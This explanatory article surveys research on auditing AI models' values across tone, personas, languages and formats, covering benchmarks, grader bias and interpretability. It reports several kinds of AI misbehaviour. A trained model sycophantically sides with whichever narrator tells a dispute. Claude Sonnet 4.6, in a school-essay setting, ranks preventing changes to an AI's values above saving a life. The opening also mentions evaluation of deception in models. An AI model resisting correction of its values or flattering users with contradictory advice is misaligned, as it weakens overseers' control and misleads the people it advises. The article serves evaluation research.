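MASK doesn't count evasion as lying or measure what a model leaves out, so a consoling reply that never mentions the $20 loss could pass. Its labels can also be wrong about single conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between these labels and the verdicts of a model that read the whole transcript. The errors matter less when an auditor only wants to know which of two models is more honest, which is how the benchmark's creators mostly used it.

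The larger gap concerns values, because Ren and colleagues left out matters of opinion in order to test models on verifiable facts. An auditor could still ask a model neutrally whether founders should hear bad news plainly, and then see whether it gives bad news plainly to a founder who is crying. But a mismatch would be harder to interpret, since the model might sincerely think that this founder is an exception. The auditor would have to ask neutrally about that exact case, including the fact that the founder is crying.

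### A model that sounds surer

Training can also make a model sound firmer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind rewarded a small model, Gemma 4 4B, for arguing well about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five assigned standpoints: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. Each time, it wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it preferred.

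The model learned to sound sure of whichever position it was given. It used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" and "even if" less. Its sentences became shorter, and it went from weighing duties against each other to stating what followed from them. Of the stylistic features the researchers tracked, 86% moved in the same direction under all five standpoints. The model wasn't becoming more Kantian, since it used fewer Kantian terms even when arguing as a Kantian.

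After training, the share of replies to 1,391 everyday disputes that gave only indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring. A larger model that rescored the replies found a smaller drop, of 10.6 percentage points. An auditor could easily mistake this change for firmer values. A simple invariance test would have supported that reading, because training also more than halved how often swapping the options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous dilemmas.

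But the trained model sided with the narrator almost as often as before, in 44.0% of cases compared with 45.3%. In these cases, the model was given the same dispute from each side and agreed with both narrators. For example, it would tell each of two sisters that she must stand her ground. A model committed to fairness should blame the same person whoever is telling the story. The rate could be lowered, since showing the original model four worked examples reduced it to 26.8%.

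The new register arguably makes that failure worse. A hedged answer at least suggests that the adviser isn't certain, so the reader may ask someone else. Without the caveats, the answer sounds confident, even though the judgment would have gone the other way if her sister had written first.

Even the model's improved consistency under reordering did not extend to every task. When the researchers asked the trained model to choose the better of two human-written arguments, swapping the arguments reversed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. It also became slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable, with accuracy falling from 56.5% to 53.4%. The team trained one small model, once in each configuration, so larger models may respond differently. The case still shows that training can improve an invariance score without improving the underlying judgment. An auditor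 who tests whether a model's answers change with the order of the options should therefore also test whether they change when a different person tells the story.

### Assigned characters

Telling a model to play someone else changes more than its tone. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 131 relationship disputes that had split human readers evenly. The researchers created 500 characters by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. In each role, the model rated who was to blame, from 1 for the author of the story to 5 for the other people in it.

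Ideology and personality moved the ratings most. Characters from the libertarian left blamed the author least, and those from the authoritarian right most. Conscientious characters were harsher, while open and agreeable ones were more lenient. Social class made no significant difference. For three of the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick), the characters changed how strongly the ratings leaned towards blaming the author, but every group still blamed the author more than the other people on average, as the models did with no character.

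Not all of this should count against the models. A model that plays an authoritarian but judges like a libertarian has failed to follow its instructions, so a political character works better as a positive control than as an invariance test. Personality instructions are more ambiguous, because "agreeable" could describe how someone talks or how readily they forgive, and the instruction doesn't specify which to change. The leniency of the agreeable characters resembles what happened to the warm models, though nobody can say which rating is correct in these disputes.

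Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a character from ordinary noise. Fifteen models each played 100 characters and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values, rating every item from 0 to 5, ten times over. The researchers calculated two numbers for each model:

robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation when the same character repeats an item)

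susceptibility = average, over all items, of the standard deviation between the characters' mean ratings

Robustness varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, so its repeated ratings typically differed by less than 0.01 points. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 scored about 3.3, a spread of 0.3 points. Susceptibility varied much less, with ratings moving by 0.66 to 1.04 points when a model's character changed, and it had almost no correlation with robustness. Getting the same answer from a model ten times is therefore little evidence that it would give that answer in another role.

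The large gap in robustness is partly due to the low temperature, 0.1, that Costa and colleagues used. In the models they tested at several temperatures, robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose. They also suggest that susceptibility comes mainly from a model's original training, because it didn't differ significantly between developers. But they tested only 15 models from six developers, which could easily be too few to detect a difference.

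*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that longer, richer role descriptions usually moved larger models' political answers further from their default than a short label did. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most results slightly towards the centre. An auditor who compares a one-line "blunt adviser" with a full-page biography of a gentle one would therefore be varying detail as well as tone.

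A better test would use pairs of character descriptions of equal length. In one pair, the two advisers would differ only in how they talk, with one curt and the other soothing. In another, they would talk alike but disagree about whether founders should gamble their savings. The model's verdict on the dog-food plan should differ no more between the curt and soothing advisers than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt, but it may reasonably change with the adviser's attitude to risk. If the soothing adviser recommends a launch as often as the adviser who favors gambling savings, the model has treated an instruction about tone as an instruction about values.

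## Values counted in real conversations and in forced trade-offs

Researchers wrote most of the questions in the experiments so far, so the results may not show how a model treats the people who use it. Anthropic's researchers have also counted the values that Claude expresses in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. The counts differ between models and between languages. To interpret them, an auditor has to know whether a label such as "warmth" describes how Claude talks or what it recommends.

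### How a conversation becomes a list of values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 anonymised Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote short labels for the values it found in Claude's replies, producing 3,307 different labels, including "transparency" and "filial piety".

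The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply, whether or not Claude named it. Suppose a user complains that her job isn't the one she signed up for. The label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests that she reshape the role herself, or "professional growth" if it suggests that she use the job to learn new skills. Those two labels reflect different advice. But a reply can be labeled "professionalism" or "clarity" for its manner alone, and these are among the most common labels (22.9% and 16.6% of conversations), along with "thoroughness" (14.3%).

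Human reviewers found that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time, which makes them credible as descriptions. However, a reviewer can agree that a reply shows professionalism without deciding whether that professionalism is in the tone or the judgment.

The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When people expressed "authenticity", Claude often did too, and it strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations. Some of this overlap is probably real agreement, but a model that just repeats the user's words may be labelled the same way.

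### From 3,307 labels to four axes

For the July 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, did the marking.

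The researchers next looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies marked as warm were often also marked as encouraging and positive, and less often as rigorous and accurate, forming an axis from warmth to rigor. The other three axes run from deference to caution, from depth to brevity, and from candor to execution, which means producing a polished and confident answer. The Decoder notes that the ends of an axis aren't always opposites. A single conversation could show both candor and execution, although more warmth tended to come with less rigor.

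The researchers adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Without this step, Claude might look warm in Hindi only because Hindi speakers had asked for more help with personal letters. But the adjustment can't remove every difference between users. In the 2025 study, Claude found no value that the user explicitly stated in 54.9% of conversations, and people reveal a lot through tone that they never state. The adjustment also doesn't account for the quality of what users submit. If the business plans in Hindi were better, Claude would be right to sound more encouraging about them.

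Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after these adjustments. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, any four of them would capture about 1.2%, so the axes reflect real patterns. But most of the differences between conversations lie outside them, and two models could match on all four axes and still differ on a value an auditor cares about.

### Differences between models and languages

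The reported averages for the three models lie between 0.08 and 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth (0.17), deference (0.14) and brevity (0.14). Opus 4.6 leans slightly towards rigor (0.10), deference (0.09) and brevity (0.08).

These differences are small, as Anthropic acknowledges. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are furthest apart on deference and caution, by 0.38 standard deviations. If positions on the axis roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. An average also can't show whether Opus 4.7 is slightly more cautious everywhere or, more worryingly for an auditor, much more cautious in a few kinds of conversation.

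The study's vivid descriptions of behaviour come from the particular values on which the models differ most, so they don't summarise the whole axis. Opus 4.7 more often flags risks without being asked and criticises users' work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often jokes, comforts people and affirms their ideas. With equal samples, the three models' averages should sum to zero, which would put Opus 4.7 at about 0.07, just behind Opus 4.6, although the researchers say Opus 4.7 leans furthest towards rigor.

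Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It was especially candid in Dutch, where it admitted its errors, and leaned towards execution in Indonesian. Languages differed more on the warmth and candor axes than on the other two.

### Whether each axis measures manner or commitment

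Each axis mixes labels for how Claude says something with labels for what it says. The table gives an example of each for the dog-food seller.

| Axis | A difference in manner | A difference in content |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Claude adds "It's your decision" to the same warning | Claude warns her about a risk she didn't ask about, or leaves it out |
| Warmth or rigor | Claude is polite and jokes with her | Claude praises the plan, or corrects its figures |
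| Depth or brevity | Claude takes five paragraphs or two lines to explain the same loss | The shorter reply leaves out the loss |
| Candor or execution | Claude adds "I think" to a firm recommendation | Claude admits that it doesn't know her market, or hides it |

The deference axis comes closest to measuring a commitment, because its cautious end consists largely of warnings and steps to reduce harm. The depth axis mostly measures style, unless a reply is so short that it omits something important. Candor is harder to classify, because admitting an error is honest but hedging can be purely stylistic, as the earlier experiment with ambiguous social situations showed.

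Warmth mixes style and substance more than the other three do. In Hindi and Arabic, it appeared as polite language, humour and affirmation of people's ideas and work. Politeness and humour are matters of style, but affirming an idea is a judgment about it. The rigor in English and Russian included correcting details and asking for evidence, which also affect what a user learns.

The axis closest to a commitment was one of the two that varied least between languages, which is mildly reassuring. But even a clear difference in content doesn't establish a commitment. The researchers could test for one by measuring Claude's caution on half the topics, such as health and money, and checking whether it predicts how often Claude warns people about the other half. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes the results as patterns in Claude's responses and does not attribute the values to Claude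 as an agent.

### One business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic's example of two people who submit the same business plan illustrates what the averages might mean. The study compared different conversations with different users, so it doesn't show what Claude would say about one plan in both languages.

Suppose Claude tells the dog-food seller in Hindi that her research is impressive and that she should wait to launch until customers cost less to win. In Russian, it tells her that she has overlooked a $20 loss per customer and shouldn't launch. The labels for the Hindi reply would probably include warmth and encouragement, while those for the Russian reply would include rigor and accuracy. The replies would lie towards opposite ends of the axis even though they give the same advice. A second Hindi reply that offered the same praise but told her to launch in spring could lie very close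 to the first.

To tell these cases apart, the researchers could have a grader record only what each reply recommends, whether it states the loss, and how likely it makes failure sound. Anthropic could add these three items to its existing labels and check whether warmer replies also give more favourable verdicts. That comparison would still involve different plans, so a better test would submit the same plan many times in both languages, along with a version that makes a profit. Readers fluent in each language could then judge whether the extra warmth changes only the wording, weakens the warning or changes the verdict.

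The result would not show which language has the better version. Different conversational norms might justify some of the variation, but Anthropic also raises the possibility that Claude matches its intended behaviour less closely in some languages and serves their speakers less well. The researchers haven't measured how the differences affect users. They also don't know what variation speakers of each language want, and suggest asking them. Asking makes sense for politeness and humour, but a founder can't say whether she wants a softer warning about her losses until she knows about them.

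### Graders that respond to style

All these counts depend on a model reading the replies correctly, and studies have repeatedly found that model graders react to style. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes early work by Zheng and colleagues showing that graders favour longer answers and answers from their own family of models, and work by Wu and Aji showing that they can prefer an eloquent answer to a more accurate one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that rich formatting and fake references sway both model graders and people. A grader may also mistake polite or emotional wording for quality, a problem that *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) calls sentiment bias.

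Newer graders have overcome some of these biases but not others. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. The models could call a tie, so he calculated:

style bias = share of choices for the formatted answer − share of choices for the plain answer

An unbiased grader would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Bias towards whichever answer came first, a major concern in earlier work, was at most 0.04. Some preference for formatting might be reasonable because it can make an answer easier to read, but the four most biased models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who judged 30 of the pairs.

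Language can have a similar effect, and the pattern looks like Anthropic's. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had models grade professional human translations of the same answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. They also tested reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. Those models gave higher scores to Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew, and the lowest to English.

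Graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues suspected that models score more generously when they are less sure what good writing looks like, but uncertainty explained only part of the effect. Mistranslated grading instructions can't fully explain it either, because the reward models received no instructions. The effect was at least as large in two other graders, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, though neither is close to the best models of late 2026.

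These graders scored quality, whereas Sonnet 4.6 marked whether values were present, so the results don't show that Anthropic's labels are wrong. They do suggest that the warmth in Hindi and Arabic could come from the grader marking warmth more readily in those languages. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, and still couldn't rule out some remaining bias. Agreement with users' impressions of the models does little to rule it out, because users may be responding to the same surface features as the grader.

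Graders are commonly checked on whether they pick the better of two answers, but this check would miss differences in how they score across languages. In most languages, Zhou and colleagues' graders picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, yet the share of answers above a fixed passing score differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In both English and Ukrainian, one reward model correctly ranked a reply that challenged a loaded question about free speech above one that accepted the question's premise. But it gave the worse reply a failing score of −4.51 in English and a passing score of +3.57 in Ukrainian.

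Using several graders doesn't necessarily solve this. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that writing the grading instructions in the language of the answer raised some graders' scores and lowered others' for the same answers, so the average can look stable while every grader is biased. It would be safer to test each grader on translated replies whose labels people have already agreed on, and to report its errors for each language.

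### Forcing a choice between values

A reply can be both warm and rigorous, but sometimes a model has to give up one value for another. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 300,000 generated requests that set two of Claude's 3,307 values against each other. In one, the model has to advise whether an internet company that serves both rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

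The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Graders scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 cases, and in more than 70,000 cases some models favoured a value that others opposed. Claude models more often prioritised ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often prioritised efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often prioritised "emotional depth and authentic connection".

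The advice on pricing is a choice that an auditor can identify in any tone. "Emotional depth" is harder to separate from style, since a model could show it by writing movingly about the same recommendation. Claude models did most of the grading, so it has the same weakness as before. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the list of values came from Claude's conversations, which favours the values Claude tends to express.

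Consistent scores would be better evidence of a commitment if they predicted new choices. A researcher writing as Tim on the Alignment Forum tested this with 43,960 of the requests. He gave each value a strength, *θ*, for each model, and fitted this rule:

log-odds that the model favours value A over value B = *θ*(A) − *θ*(B) + wording bias

The last term accounts for requests that nudge the model towards one of the two values. After fitting the rule to 90% of the data, Tim used it to predict the rest. It was right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. So some models have a fairly stable order of priorities across requests, while others either lack one or have one that these labels don't capture.

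Tim also checked 20 pairs of values in longer conversations, and the predictions again did better than chance. He had chosen pairs on which the models seemed to have strong preferences, which made success more likely. One pair was "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". Grok 4 strongly preferred the first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second, but both are storytelling styles. A model's preferences about style can be predictable too, so an auditor has to check what a preference is about as well as whether it is stable.

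### Stated values and later advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models endorse with the advice they give. Their test, VALDI, contains 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each one, the model indicates whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition. Separately, it writes a reply to the person, either immediately or after reasoning in four steps. Model graders then mark the reply's stance on the same ten values.

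With −1 for discourage, 0 for neutral and +1 for encourage, the gap for one scenario is:

distance = (sum of |stated value − value in the reply|) / 20

GPT-4o's average distance was 0.17 when it replied immediately, equivalent to being one step off on three to four of the ten values. When it reasoned before replying, the distance rose slightly to 0.18. On a separate measure of agreement, reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B less consistent and Gemini 3 Flash slightly more consistent.

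Reply length may explain part of this gap. VALDI treats a reply as neutral on any value it doesn't mention. Suppose a model says that advice to the dog-food seller should encourage security, independence, achievement and kindness, and then tells her in two lines to wait. The graders might find only security in the reply and record three mismatches, even though the advice contradicts none of the four values. A longer reply with the same recommendation could score better by mentioning all four.

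The researchers then had another system compare each reply with the model's stated values and rewrite it to fit. Two rounds of rewriting reduced GPT-4o's distance from 0.168 to 0.108. Correcting the model's written reasoning and then letting it produce a new reply barely helped. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that developers should check values in the final text instead of relying on reasoning to produce them.

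The same grading method guided the rewriting and scored the results, so the rewrites may be partly tailored to the grader, whose labels agreed only moderately well with people's (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). In blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten replies 65% to 68% of the time, excluding ties, but they were judging how well each reply matched the stated values. A rewrite that adds a sentence about financial security but still tells the seller to launch may match her adviser's stated values better without doing anything to protect her savings. Recording the recommended action before and after each rewrite would show how often the advice itself changed.

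Free-form replies can also reveal instability that multiple-choice answers hide. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each question ten times and counting a flip if any answer differed. The models rated how closely they resembled people with various values and chose between two actions in 1,613 social dilemmas.

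| Model | Self-descriptions that flipped | Choices of action that flipped | Dilemmas with the same stance in ten free replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 100% | 0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 27.0% | 41.8% |

GLM4 never changed its choice of action, although it kept changing its description of itself. Some of this difference comes from the format, since the self-descriptions had six options and the dilemmas only two. When the models wrote freely about the dilemmas, no model took the same stance in all ten replies for more than 58% of them. The models often repeated the question without taking a position, which a forced choice would have prevented.

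A model's choices can also be consistent for a trivial reason, such as the order of the options. Llama 3 tended to pick the second option, and when Du and colleagues changed the order, it chose the same action only 44.6% of the time. In another test, a second copy of the model argued for the other option, and Llama 3 gave way after one round in 91.9% of the dilemmas. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

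### Choices in a changed register

The closest study to a choice-based test of register is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model reasoned briefly and then chose between two options, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, or with no writing task.

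Some choices were between countries, such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons.

Other choices were between outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money or avoiding a shutdown. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Models put saving lives above receiving money whatever they were writing. Closer decisions were less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none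 in the other settings.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares the extremes of five estimates. Two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55, which is still large for a supposedly fixed value.

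But the settings changed more than register. A Reddit post has different readers from a school essay, and a video script makes the model speak as the user. The model may have chosen what a typical Reddit user would say in order to make the post convincing. The researchers accept that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. They also found that the bare question produced formal, heavily hedged reasoning, so an auditor can't treat a plain prompt as stylistically neutral.

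Other studies change one part of the manner or test a narrower set of choices:

- *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary chat with JSON, a rigid data format. Some models' habitual answers, such as always naming gouda when asked for a cheese, weakened or disappeared in JSON, and new habits appeared.
- *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) covers 600 questions about personal relationships in 12 languages. Models chose confrontation more often when told to act as a native speaker than when they generated the advice in the language itself.
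- Mazeika and colleagues, whose method Trhlik and colleagues adapted, found that models' preferences between outcomes stayed coherent when they translated the questions into seven languages.
- The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but combines each model's choices between people, companies and countries into a single ranking. That ranking can't show whether a different register would change the order.

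None of these tests keeps the task, the audience and the facts the same while changing only the register. An auditor could build one in two parts. The first would hold the verdict fixed and let the model choose the words, as Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did. They told models how many stars out of five a speaker would privately give a friend's cake, and asked which of eight phrases the speaker would use. People who want to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing". From such choices, the researchers estimated three weights:

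value of a phrase = *w*₁ × how well it conveys the rating + *w*₂ × how good it makes the listener feel + *w*₃ × how well it shows the balance the speaker wants to project between the two

Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to conveying the rating. Instructions to be kind or informative shifted the models' weighting in the expected direction, and by more than the same goals shifted people's. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old, but the method would suit the Hindi and Russian comparison. Because the model is given the rating, a difference between the languages would show how much more it softens the same verdict in one than in the other.

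The second part would hold the words fixed and let the model choose the action. Suppose the seller asks a model to pay a supplier's deposit if it thinks her plan is ready. The model can only press "pay" or "hold", so its choice carries no tone. The auditor tells it to talk to her briskly in some runs and consolingly in others, and varies her result per customer from a $20 loss to a $20 profit. If the model starts paying at a $2 profit when brisk and at a $6 loss when consoling, the change in tone shifts its threshold for paying by $8 per customer.

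The model would press the button before writing to her in half the runs and after writing in the other half. If the gap appears only when it writes first, producing the consoling message has probably influenced the decision. The auditor would repeat the test in Hindi and Russian, with neutral rewordings to measure the noise. The auditor should also check the messages, because a model could hold the payment and still tell her that the plan looks wonderful.

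## Whether models represent meaning independently of language

Behavioural tests can show that a model gives the same advice in Hindi and Russian, but not whether both answers come from one internal judgment or from two separate ones. To find out, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

A model computes its activations in a series of *layers*. Each layer updates the results of the one before, and the last layer determines the next word. Researchers often describe the activations in terms of *features*, patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a concept or a language. A feature for smallness might be active whenever the text mentions something small and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing a feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

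### The opposite of "small"

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. They reported that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages. They divided the task into an operation (finding an opposite), a concept (small) and an output language, then swapped the features for one part at a time.

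| Part | Swap | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" features replaced with "synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Concept | "Small" features replaced with "hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Features that mark one language replaced with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

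Each swap changed one part of the answer and left the others unchanged, so each group of features helps cause the answer. The English features for "hot" also worked in French and Chinese sentences. If Claude used unrelated features for heat in French, the English features would probably have produced nonsense in the French sentences.

To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, which may push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Their method also misses the part of the route from "opposite" to "large" that runs through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones.

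One adjective says little about how common sharing is, so the researchers also compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

Translations of the same paragraph shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was largest for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The result supports a trend towards more sharing, but it doesn't measure sharing in current models because Haiku is now several generations old.

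### The same task in an open model

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the task on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anthropic had found features using a separately trained network that only approximates the original model. Arora and colleagues worked directly with neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer. They asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, including Hindi and Russian, for a total of 54 prompts.

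They estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer, and then scored how well that contribution picked out prompts with a given property, such as being in Hindi:

score = chance that the neuron contributes more to a random Hindi prompt than to a random prompt in another language

A score of 0.5 means the neuron carries no information about Hindi, while 0 or 1 means it separates the prompts perfectly. The researchers looked closely at neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

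Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language. They appeared at every depth, with a large peak in the final layers. Only tens encoded the concept, such as "hot", and these were in the early and middle layers. One early neuron responded to both the German *kalter* and the Spanish *fría*, which are forms of "cold". Neurons for the attribute, the scale that a word shares with its opposite (temperature, for "hot" and "cold"), appeared only in the middle layers.

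This layout resembles Claude's, although the model, developer and method were different. But the neuron scores are based on estimated contributions, which are weaker evidence than a successful swap. The researchers also found no neuron that stood for "opposite" in every prompt and none that controlled the output language alone, so an auditor should probably not expect a single neuron for honesty either.

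### From "thinking in English" to shared concepts

Earlier researchers had asked whether models translate everything into English before processing it. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which shows the word a model would produce if a middle layer were its last.

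When Llama 2 translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the logit lens showed no sensible word in the first half of the layers. Then it showed the English word "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers hold an abstract concept that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back.

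*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends this idea to other kinds of input, proposing that models represent text in different languages, arithmetic, images and sound in one shared space, much as some neuroscientists think a central hub in the brain combines knowledge from different senses. In its experiments, using English words to change the models' activations had the expected effect even when the input wasn't in English.

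The logit lens shows which tokens a layer's activations resemble, but not how the model uses them. *Activation patching* tests this by copying activations from one run into another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used this method on Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked the model to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the "book" prompt into the same layer at the end of the "lemon" prompt, then let the model finish. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts.

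| Layer at which they copied | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying at the early layers changed nothing. From layer 12 it changed the output language, and from layer 17 it changed the concept as well. So the model determined the output language before the concept.

Two explanations still fit. Llama might represent a lemon separately from any language, or it might represent a specifically French lemon and have learned how to get from French to Chinese. If concept and language are separate, the activations for a word should be roughly a sum:

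activation = concept part + language part

If a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its activations for "book" across several languages should keep the concept part and blend only the language parts. If concept and language are inseparable, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. When the researchers inserted such averages, Llama could still translate them, and its accuracy improved. The finding held in six other models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

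This is strong evidence for shared concepts, at least for words such as "book" and "lemon" that have close equivalents in most languages. Shared concepts would also help explain why safety training in English alone carries over to other languages, an older observation that Dumas and colleagues mention. But concepts of values may not be shared across languages as readily. A model might learn one concept of a lemon from all its training text but several concepts of respect, because speakers of different languages use their words for respect differently.

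### Sharing beyond single words

Newer models seem to share more than older ones. For *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the researchers tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in six languages. They looked for neurons whose removal consistently changed how a model processed a language. They called a neuron shared if it mattered in all six languages and exclusive if it didn't, and compared the damage from removing each kind:

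importance = (damage from removing shared neurons / number of shared neurons) / (damage from removing exclusive neurons / number of exclusive neurons)

Shared and exclusive neurons each made up about 0.3% of a typical model's neurons. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did almost no damage. Within a model family, later generations had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and the shared neurons became more important.

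This measure is a rough guide to shared meaning. A neuron that mattered in English, French and German but not in Swahili counted as exclusive, so some of the growth may just mean that newer models handle Swahili and Thai better. The researchers also measured damage by how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, so a neuron that helps with sentence endings in every language would score well without representing any concept.

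Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for representations of meaning that don't depend on language. They wrote 18 kinds of reasoning, such as putting things in order or following a chain of causes, in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they found ten directions in the activations that varied with the reasoning but hardly at all with the format. When they copied only the activations along those directions between two versions of the same problem, 90% to 96% of the model's most likely next words stayed the same, compared with 44% to 56% when they copied all the activations.

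The high figure is partly expected, because changing only ten of a model's thousands of directions barely changes the model. A more demanding test is to insert a different concept and check that the answer changes to match, as with "book" and "lemon". Even in the middle layers, the activations were organised mainly by format. Their correlation with format peaked at 0.43 to 0.53, depending on the model, while their correlation with the reasoning peaked at only 0.10 to 0.20.

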